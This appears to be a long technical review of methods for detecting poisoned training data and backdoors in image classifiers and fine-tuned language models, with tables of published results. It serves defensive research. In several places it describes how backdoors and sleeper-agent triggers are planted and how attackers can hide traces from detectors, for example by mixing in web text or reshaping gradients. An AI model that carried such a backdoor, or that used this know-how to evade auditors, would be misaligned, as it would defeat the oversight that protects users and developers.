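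A filter that catches nearly all the poison may still leave a working backdoor. With the fixed trigger and 5% of the training set poisoned, the best filter removed 15% of the data, and only 0.17% of the remaining examples were poisoned. It must therefore have caught about 97% of the poison, yet the backdoor still worked in 28% of tests. Across all their experiments, Le and colleagues found that the share of poison caught was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of remaining examples that were clean was a better guide (0.76).

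An auditor cannot calculate either figure without knowing which examples are poisoned. The researchers knew which ones were when they chose the best settings in the table, so the results at those settings are an upper limit on what tuning can achieve. An auditor could tune the filter on poison they planted themselves, but the best settings depended on the trigger and the amount of poison, so settings tuned this way may not suit the attacker's poison.

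The researchers also tried a newer language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison. When they increased the number of vectors from 10 to 50, the adapted trigger's success rate fell from 25% to 12.5%, and the randomly varied trigger's fell from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test cases.

### Recent uses

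The same detectors are now used in larger systems, particularly in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. Nobody holds the whole training set, so each client has to search its own data for poisoned examples. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* used SPECTRE to separate malicious clients from honest ones and proved, in a simplified setting, that this prevents the model from learning the backdoor.

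In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each client runs spectral signatures and activation clustering, then trains a small generator to imitate the images that either method flags. The server combines the generators and trains the finished model to give noncommittal answers to the images they produce. Averaged over several attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced backdoor success from 98.4% to 4.0% and accuracy on clean images from 81.7% to 77.9%.

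It is unclear how much of this success comes from detecting poison. The clustering step flags the smaller group in every class, even on honest clients, so many of the flagged images must be clean. When Wehbi and colleagues switched off one of the two detectors, backdoor success never exceeded 9.8%. They did not test random flagging, which would show whether the detectors did more than supply images for the unlearning step.

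*GradSentry* (2026) is meant to filter out poisoned examples before a language model is fine-tuned on them. For each example, it calculates the gradient for the model's output layer and measures its spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the gradient. The reasoning is that clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already knows, so their gradients follow a few established directions, while a poisoned example also has to teach the backdoor, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The method does not measure how training on one example affects another.

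### What produces the signal

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE find poisoned examples that share a feature the network has learned to rely on. A trigger of a few pixels hardly changes an image, but it perfectly predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies the network's response to it. When Tang and colleagues pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes, the network gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label, even when all the poisoned training images had come from a single class.

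This is gradient coupling through a shared feature. Each training step on a marked image strengthens the network's response to the mark, which changes the activations of all other marked images, including unseen ones, as in the model with three weights. A marked image from outside the training set should therefore get a high outlier score too, so the score reveals that an image contains the trigger but not whether the network trained on it.

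These results also don't suggest that training on examples together leaves a general mark on them. The network trained on thousands of clean birds in the same run as the poisoned planes, and often in the same batches. If joint training alone left a mark, the clean birds would have it too, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart from the poisoned planes.

Poison without a trigger provides a rough test of this explanation. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) trained three models on pairs of task descriptions and Python code. The poisoned pairs kept the original description but replaced the code with an insecure version that did the same job. Although the models had trained on all the poisoned pairs together, neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate those pairs. The dataset had only 1,610 pairs, and insecure code comes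 in many forms, so the poisoned examples may have had too little in common to form a group.

A detector can also wrongly flag a harmless subgroup as poisoned, because the examples in a harmless subgroup can share a strong feature too. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is no different in kind from any other feature.

These methods are hard to apply to hidden training in language models, both when the poisoned share is very small and when it is large. The share for Souly and colleagues' largest model was 0.00016%. With that value as ε, the lemma requires a separation of about 1,900σ, and ordinary text has no class labels for dividing it into smaller groups. In Sheshadri and colleagues' models with hidden objectives, half the fine-tuning transcripts demonstrated the planted behaviour. Clustering might separate these from the ordinary conversations, but the two groups would be the same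 size, so an auditor would have to read some of each to find out which was planted.

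## Can the influence of training examples on each other expose a poisoned group?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering detect coupling only indirectly, through the group that marked images form in the activations. A developer with the whole training set could instead measure influence, which is how much the trained model's output on one example changes when another is included in training. Poisoned examples that share a trigger should influence one another strongly.

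### Measuring influence by retraining

The obvious way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the network without it, but that takes one new network per example, and ordinary variation between training runs can hide the example's effect. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead trained each network on a random subset of the data, so every network provides information about all the examples.

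For a fixed input x, a datamodel predicts the output of a network trained on a subset S′ by adding up one weight for each example in S′:

f(x; S′) ≈ Σ wᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in S′.

The weight wᵢ(x) is the influence of example i on x. The output f is the margin, meaning the score for the correct label minus the highest other score. With m networks trained on subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, the researchers choose the weights that minimise

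(1/m) Σⱼ (f(x; Sⱼ) − Σ wᵢ(x))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ(x)|,

where the inner sum runs over the examples in Sⱼ and the last term pushes small weights to zero. If x is itself a training example, they use only the networks that did not train on it. This excludes the effect of x on its own output, which the split-half test cannot separate from coupling.

Adding up weights is a crude description of training, but on new random subsets its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs. For half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the total), chosen using the weights, was enough to make the network misclassify the test image. Estimating the weights takes a lot of computation, however. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which takes about a week on eight graphics cards at their rate of 40,000 a day.

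### Estimating influence from gradients

Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. For a single output f(x), the coupling formula puts the effect of one training step on xᵢ at about −η ∇f(x)·∇ℓ(xᵢ). Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, extend this to the fully trained model. If training gave slightly more weight to xᵢ, the output on x would change in proportion to

−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

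H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how all the weights would move to a new minimum. The formula is accurate for linear models but often inaccurate for deep networks.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the trained network as if it were linear in its weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression. They compress each example's gradient to a much shorter vector φ by random projection, then use a standard formula for leaving out one example. In its simplest form, the influence of xᵢ on x is

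φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where the rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of xᵢ. As in the coupling formula, the influence is large when the two gradients align and the model is wrong about xᵢ.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the training data. TRAK predicted these outputs as well as datamodels did, and it used 100 to 1,000 times less computation. They also applied TRAK to a language model with 300 million parameters.

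TRAK's approximations still cause large errors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples by influence, but does separate strongly influential examples from weak ones. That might be enough to find a group of poisoned examples. However, the paper's main theorems require more training examples than weights, and they compare an example's influence on itself with its influence on an unrelated input. If two poisoned examples share only a trigger, their influence on each other falls somewhere between those two cases. By the paper's bounds, compressing gradients to 1% of their original length also makes the ratio between the two kinds of influence about ten times smaller.

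### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

Even perfect measurements of influence would not identify poison by themselves, because natural features also make examples influence one another. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrate this with two experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". The altered pictures were correctly labelled and looked fairly realistic, so a detector would have no obvious reason to treat them differently from genuine photographs of cats in hats.

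The second experiment left the training data unchanged. Pasting a tennis ball onto a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". This meets most definitions of a backdoor, although nobody had planted it.

They conclude that every detector needs some assumption about the data or the attack, which an attacker can try to violate. For example, detectors that look for small triggers would miss the hats. This argument is convincing for a detector that has only the data. But a developer may also know where each example came from, and could use that to distinguish a planted hat from a natural one.

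### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a detector to flag the weaker one first.

To define strength, let g(k) be the average output on examples that contain a feature, for networks trained on exactly k other examples with that feature. The k-strength is

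s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such example. The assumption compares features that occur in the same number of examples, p. If each network trains on a fraction α of the data, the trigger's strength at k = αp must exceed that of every other feature by some margin δ.

They illustrated this with the red-square attack on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, training 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then grouped the networks by how many poisoned images each had trained on. The output on poisoned images that the networks had not trained on rose with that number, while the output on clean images stayed the same. This directly measures coupling between poisoned examples, but it covers only part of the curve, because a random half of the data almost always contains between 210 and 290 of the 500 poisoned images.

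This limitation also affects the assumption. An attack works only if g is low without poison and high with all of it, so the curve must rise steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at αp.

### Finding the group

Datamodels make it possible to calculate the strength of a feature without knowing what the feature is. For a candidate group G of p examples out of n, the strength is approximately the average over all z in G of

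(1/p) Σ wᵢ(z) for i in G − (1/(n − p)) Σ wᵢ(z) for i outside G.

The second term is there because all subsets have the same size, so including another group member means leaving out a non-member. The poisoned examples should be the group with the highest value.

A matrix of six examples shows how the search works. A, B and C carry a planted trigger, and D, E and F are ordinary pictures from one class. Each entry is the influence of the column's example on the row's example.

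| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the group ABC, each row sums to 12 inside the group and has nothing outside, so the score is 12/3 = 4. DEF scores 2/3. Mixed groups score lower because their members lose influence from examples left outside the group. ABD scores −0.22 and ADE scores −1.33.

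A dataset of 50,000 examples has too many groups to check them all. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start with a random group and repeatedly make the swap that raises the score most. From ABD, the search replaces D with C and reaches ABC. From ADE, it replaces A with F and stops at DEF, because every further swap lowers the score. They therefore repeat the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes and rank examples by how often they appear in the results. Repeating the search does not help in this six-example case, where half of the 20 possible starting groups lead to ABC and half to DEF, so all six examples would tie.

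Now suppose that D, E and F show the same rare breed of dog and influence one another by 8 instead of 1. DEF then scores 16/3, or about 5.3, which is more than the planted group. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare breed as an example of a strong feature. The algorithm would work as designed, but the developer would delete the rare dogs and keep the poison.

They prove that the poisoned group has the highest score if δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' prediction error. The proof assumes an exact search, which is impractical at this size. They used a swapping procedure instead, which the proof does not cover.

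### Results on CIFAR-10

The researchers tried eight attacks, training 100,000 networks for each. In four of the attacks, the attacker changed the labels of poisoned images. In the other four, called clean-label attacks, the attacker altered only images that already had the desired label.

They first checked the assumption using the true list of poisoned images. In seven attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the remaining attack, which had 5% poison, the AUC was only 0.61. Networks trained on half of the data had already learned the trigger so well that more poison made no difference, so the estimated strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. An auditor who did not know which images were poisoned would find this problem harder to notice, and might have to try several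 fractions, training 100,000 networks for each.

Without the list, the search had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% for the attack that needed smaller subsets) and retrained. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after retraining.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Influence search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
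| Changed labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Changed labels | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Changed labels | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Changed labels | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

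The influence search was the only method that kept every attack's success rate below 4%. Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely helped against most of the attacks. SPECTRE had earlier succeeded against a single-pixel trigger, so poor settings may explain its weak results here, and the comparison may understate how well activation-based methods can work.

Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) is a stronger competitor, and it slightly outperformed the influence search on the first six attacks. It assumes that training on poisoned data does not improve accuracy on clean data. Like the influence search, it relies on how the network behaves after training on different examples, not on its activations.

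When 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images the filter removed were clean, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight attacks. Training the networks took about a day on 16 graphics cards for each attack.

### Grouping the gradients of fine-tuning data

Nobody can fine-tune a large language model 100,000 times to check one dataset. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, use one gradient per example, which they calculate before fine-tuning begins. Their method, GraCeFul, has four steps:

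1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the model's output layer.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves, and keep the 1/64 of the numbers with the lowest frequencies.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters by the angle between their vectors, and discard the smaller cluster.

A cosine transform can rotate the gradients without changing the angles between them. GraCeFul therefore groups examples whose gradients align, and which would be strongly coupled in training, except where the information it discards changes the grouping.

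The researchers poisoned 10% of the examples in four question-answering datasets and fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on them. The triggers were rare words, a sentence or a combination of words, and were meant to make the model add a sentence with a malicious link to its answer. GraCeFul caught between 87% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and no attack succeeded after filtering. CUBE, which clusters activations, caught all the poisoned examples but also discarded many clean ones. Its F1 score was between 0.25 and 0.70, compared with 0.93 to 1.00 for GraCeFul. On one dataset, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114 minutes, while ordinary fine-tuning took 252 minutes. Filtering with gradients from the first attention layer did not work, and attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

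This result may not require alignment between examples. *GradSentry*, which scores each gradient separately, detected every poisoned example in 16 tests on the same four datasets. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. It was less precise on WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, where roughly 44% of the examples it removed were clean.

The paper also reports that GraCeFul split the WebQA data in two even when it contained no poison. It kept only 52% of the examples, so it had found a natural subgroup, much like the rare dogs. *GradSentry* kept 89% of the same data. When poison made up more than half of the data, GraCeFul's F1 fell to 0.5 or below because the smaller cluster was then the clean one, while *GradSentry* averaged 0.99.

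All these attacks added the same sentence to every poisoned answer. This alone would make the gradients similar, because the gradient of the output layer depends on the words the model is trained to produce. A search for repeated sentences might also have found the poison, but neither paper includes that comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence about sleeper-agent data with varied outputs, or about transcripts that demonstrate a hidden objective in many different ways.

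### Tracing a known failure back to its source

An investigator who has already seen the model misbehave can use that failure to find which group of training examples matters. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start with one misclassified input and the whole training set. For each training example, they calculate a gradient that estimates how forgetting the example would change the final layer, and they use these gradients to divide the examples into two clusters. They then make the network forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give noncommittal answers to those examples while keeping its answers to the rest.

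If unlearning a cluster doesn't make the network less confident in the wrong answer, the method treats the cluster as clean and sets it aside. It repeats this on the remaining examples until it can't remove any more. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the loss on the attacker's label started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the network unlearned a clean cluster, but rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

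Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. It took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one graphics card, with training sets of up to 2.6 million images. Ordinary influence functions did much worse on CIFAR-10, with precision and recall below 69%. Shan and colleagues think this is because a backdoor is a group effect to which each example contributes little. On ImageNet, influence functions had not finished after 15 days on four cards.

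Spectral signatures performed almost as well as traceback on simple triggers, with 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall on CIFAR-10. But their precision fell to 43.2% when the trigger was a real pair of glasses, and to 2.1% for a backdoor in a malware detector, while traceback stayed above 99% on both. The comparison favours traceback, which starts from an observed failure. Still, its gradients seem to contain information that activations lack. In an attack designed to make poisoned and clean activations inseparable, the gradients separated the two groups, and traceback's precision and recall fell by less than 4%.

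Attackers who tried to hide from the method also weakened their own attacks. When the researchers moved the gradients of poisoned face images closer to those of clean ones, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but traceback still had a precision of 95.9%. Moving them even closer made the attack fail completely. This is some of the best evidence that a backdoor needs the gradient pattern that makes it detectable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) later adapted traceback to identify malicious participants in federated learning.

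Traceback cannot begin until someone has seen the backdoor activate, and finding that first activation is the hard part when a sleeper agent's trigger is unknown.

### Do gradient kernels improve membership tests?

An auditor with only a suspect set might hope to use the same gradients to tell whether the model trained on it. *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) proposes several such features. One is the leverage score,

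τ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ,

where kₓ holds the tangent kernel's similarities between x and a set of reference examples, K holds the similarities among the reference examples, and λ is a small constant. The score measures how well the reference examples' gradients can reproduce the gradient of x.

The paper's experiments on synthetic data, card fraud and CIFAR-10 used accuracy, confidence and similar measures instead of the kernel features, so they cannot show whether the kernel features help. In the CIFAR-10 test, the researchers trained their classifier to distinguish sets of training images from images of house numbers and from CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. The classifier mostly learned to recognise ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It gave a membership probability of 0.84 to a set of clean CIFAR-10 images that were not in the network's training data, close to the 0.93 it gave a real training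 set.

Kernel features would have a similar problem, because an unseen image with a red square has a gradient much like those of the poisoned training images.

### How far the evidence reaches

In comparisons on the same poisoned data, methods that use gradients or retraining have usually done better than those that use activation statistics, particularly against triggers designed to be hard to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues' retraining method has worked on small networks and 50,000 images, with at least 1.5% of the data poisoned. Gradient filters have worked on 7-billion-parameter models, but with at most 5,000 fine-tuning examples per dataset and at least 1% of them poisoned.

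False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using gradient filters on pretraining data than computing time, which may be manageable. At *GradSentry*'s speed, scoring 100 million short documents would take 23 to 58 days on one graphics card, or less than a day on 100 cards. In its best results on clean data, *GradSentry* wrongly removed 0.06% of the examples. At that rate, it would flag 60,000 clean documents out of 100 million. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents in an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, only about one in 240 flagged documents would be poisoned. A developer could discard every flagged document and lose little data, but would still not know whether anyone had poisoned the data.

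## Can a model's fine-tuning objective be read without the training data?

An auditor who downloads a fine-tuned language model has no training examples to cluster or filter. But many fine-tuned models start from a publicly available model, and the auditor can isolate what fine-tuning changed by comparing the two models' activations, output scores or weights. Without the original, the auditor can only study the finished model.

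### The Activation Difference Lens

An activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's activation on the same input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that these differences can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data even when the input has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

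1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. For each of the first five token positions, average the activation differences over all the samples. This leaves whatever fine-tuning changed regardless of the text.
3. Translate each average into words with a technique called Patchscope. The auditor gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserts the average difference at the last token, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents.
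4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations while it answers everyday questions. An automatic search finds the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.

Patchscope produced words such as "stocks" and "investments" for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

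Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six had learned to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word, and the last had acquired a preference for cats. The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had been fine-tuned to do. In some tests the agent could also send prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. A second language model, given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

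| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but a grade of 2 requires only identifying the broad subject. For a model trained on false claims about baking, "cake baking" would earn a 2. Higher grades require specific claims, such as the recommended oven temperature. The method therefore identifies the topic of the fine-tuning data much more reliably than what the model learned about it.

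### A love of cats, learned from numbers

The cat-loving model is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says "cat".

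In this case, comparing the models was more informative than reading the training data, which contains only numbers. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens for the activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent correctly identified the preference without sending any prompts.

Subliminal learning is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues studied it in models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A weight matrix W₀ becomes

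W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the change. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student was trained on numbers from a model that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but with a prompt that called it Qwen, it did so in only 0.9%. The prompt acted as a kind of trigger, although nobody had planted one. Minder and colleagues found the trace of the cat preference on web text without such a prompt. Activation differences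 may therefore contain a preference that the model's ordinary answers do not show, although the two teams studied different students.

### Why unrelated text reveals the objective

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example has the same theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme regardless of the input.

The coupling formula suggests how this could happen. Training on examples x₁, …, x_N changes the activation of an unrelated input x by roughly

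−η J(x) [∇ℓ(x₁) + … + ∇ℓ(x_N)],

if J(x) changes little during fine-tuning. Suppose each gradient has a part that all the examples share and a part that varies independently from one example to the next. The shared parts add up in proportion to N, while the varying parts partly cancel and grow only in proportion to √N. If the shared part is a twentieth as long as the varying part, then after 10,000 steps the shared parts add up to 500 times the length of one varying part, and the varying parts to only about 100 times. In a real model, the shared part shrinks as the theme is learned, so this exaggerates the difference.

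To test whether the trace helps the model with its fine-tuning data, Minder and colleagues removed it. With δ̄ as the average activation difference, the matrix P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned,

which restores the original model's value in that one direction and leaves everything else alone. They did this for three small models trained on false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three, by much more than when they replaced a comparison direction taken from the model's ordinary activations. On web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the trace had been making them worse at ordinary text. For the Gemma model, it rose slightly, but the comparison directions had a similar effect.

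This is strong evidence that training on a set of similar examples can leave a readable mark on the model's response to everything else. But like the outlier scores of images with a trigger, the mark only shows what the examples have in common and doesn't identify which ones the model trained on.

### When the trace fades

Because the trace makes the model worse at ordinary text, adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data should counteract it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One small Llama model lost nearly all of the trace with the first 4,000 samples, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned, so an attacker could sometimes hide the trace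 and still teach the model most of the false facts.

Broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. In another test, the researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with versions from before chat training, so the differences came from both the chat training and the narrow fine-tuning. The agent's grades were about as good as before because the narrow fine-tuning still stood out. An auditor may not need the version from just before the narrow fine-tuning.

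*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, recovers a signal that survives more mixing. The method compares the two models' logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each position in a sample of web text, it lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A word such as "cake" may still be far too improbable for the model to write, but if its score rises slightly in thousands of unrelated contexts, it will rank near the top.

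This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, and it helped the agent more. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. A version that groups tokens by the contexts in which they rise together separated cake baking from computer code in a model trained on both. It also found a group of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so the outputs had preserved a formatting detail unrelated to the planted facts.

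Another approach translates the activation difference into whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first checked that these descriptions reflect the subtraction of one activation from another. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king − man + woman", and the description named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

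They then applied autoencoders trained on four original models to the activation differences of models that hide a secret word. The autoencoders' descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the auditor did not need to ask the right question or even generate an answer. On models trained to give harmful advice, the autoencoders did better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best comparison methods.

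### Reading the change in the weights

Activations and logits depend on which text the auditor chooses. The change in a weight matrix, ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original, does not. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, by adding something in one direction of its output, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ measures how strongly it does so. Spectral signatures use the same mathematics to compare training examples, but an auditor can calculate ΔW without any.

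A hidden behaviour might dominate the first few parts if its training steps change the matrix in the same direction. For a single token, a training step changes the matrix by −η g aᵀ, where η is the learning rate, a is the input to the layer and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Steps that share the directions of both g and a add up to one large singular value. Suppose 10,000 steps of equal size change a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and 100 of them share both directions. Those 100 together produce a singular value of 100, in units of one step. If the other 9,900 pointed in random directions, none of their singular values would exceed about 7. Ordinary fine-tuning examples also have directions in common, so the contrast in a real model is smaller.

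*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this to monitor fine-tuned models. The method takes the 20 largest output directions from two matrices in each layer and measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction during normal use. It records the highest and lowest values seen so far for each direction and flags any conversation that produces a value outside that range.

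The false alarm rate falls predictably. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, this method flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing a trigger, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this backdoor's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations and widened the normal range.

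Researchers ran a million conversations through three popular chat models, Qwen, OLMo and Llama, to find out what each had learned. Another language model then summarised the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

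OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with what the model had trained on. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data but had three directions, while political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and had none. The largest directions therefore don't reliably show how much of each subject the data contained. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data don't change the model's behaviour much.

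This kind of audit can find only behaviours that appear in the conversations. The backdoor's direction may be among the largest in ΔW, but if no conversation contains the trigger, the auditor will see only what else aligns with it.

### Screening adapters without running them

Websites host thousands of LoRA adapters from unknown authors, and running each one on a wide range of prompts would take a long time. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, inspect only the adapter's weights. At one late layer, they calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices:

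- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few are extreme

They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families. In each family, it correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones.

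These results are excellent, but the test was easy. The new backdoors used the same two triggers as the classifier's training data, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the classifier's true false-alarm rate for one family could be as high as about 6%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms on a site with 10,000 adapters. The clean test adapters were trained on four general-purpose datasets. A harmless adapter that gives a fixed reply to a particular phrase might have the same statistics as a backdoored one, because it has learned the same kind of rule.

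The weights sometimes showed what the backdoor did. The researchers translated the largest output direction of one Llama matrix into its 20 most likely tokens. When 5% of the training data were poisoned, a token from the attacker's output, "HACKED", ranked about fifth on average. When 1% were poisoned, the token was usually missing from the list.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on three kinds of backdoor and tests it on a fourth. The method calculates 16 statistics for each attention head in every layer; heads are the smaller units that make up an attention matrix. The table gives the AUC for telling backdoored adapters from clean ones.

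| Type of trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-statistic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words (RIPPLE) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

PEFTGuard feeds the raw weights into a neural network. Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, so it might do better with more time. The last column gives scores for an earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which uses five statistics in total. The benchmark includes only two of the four attention matrices, so these scores do not show how well the version with 20 statistics would do.

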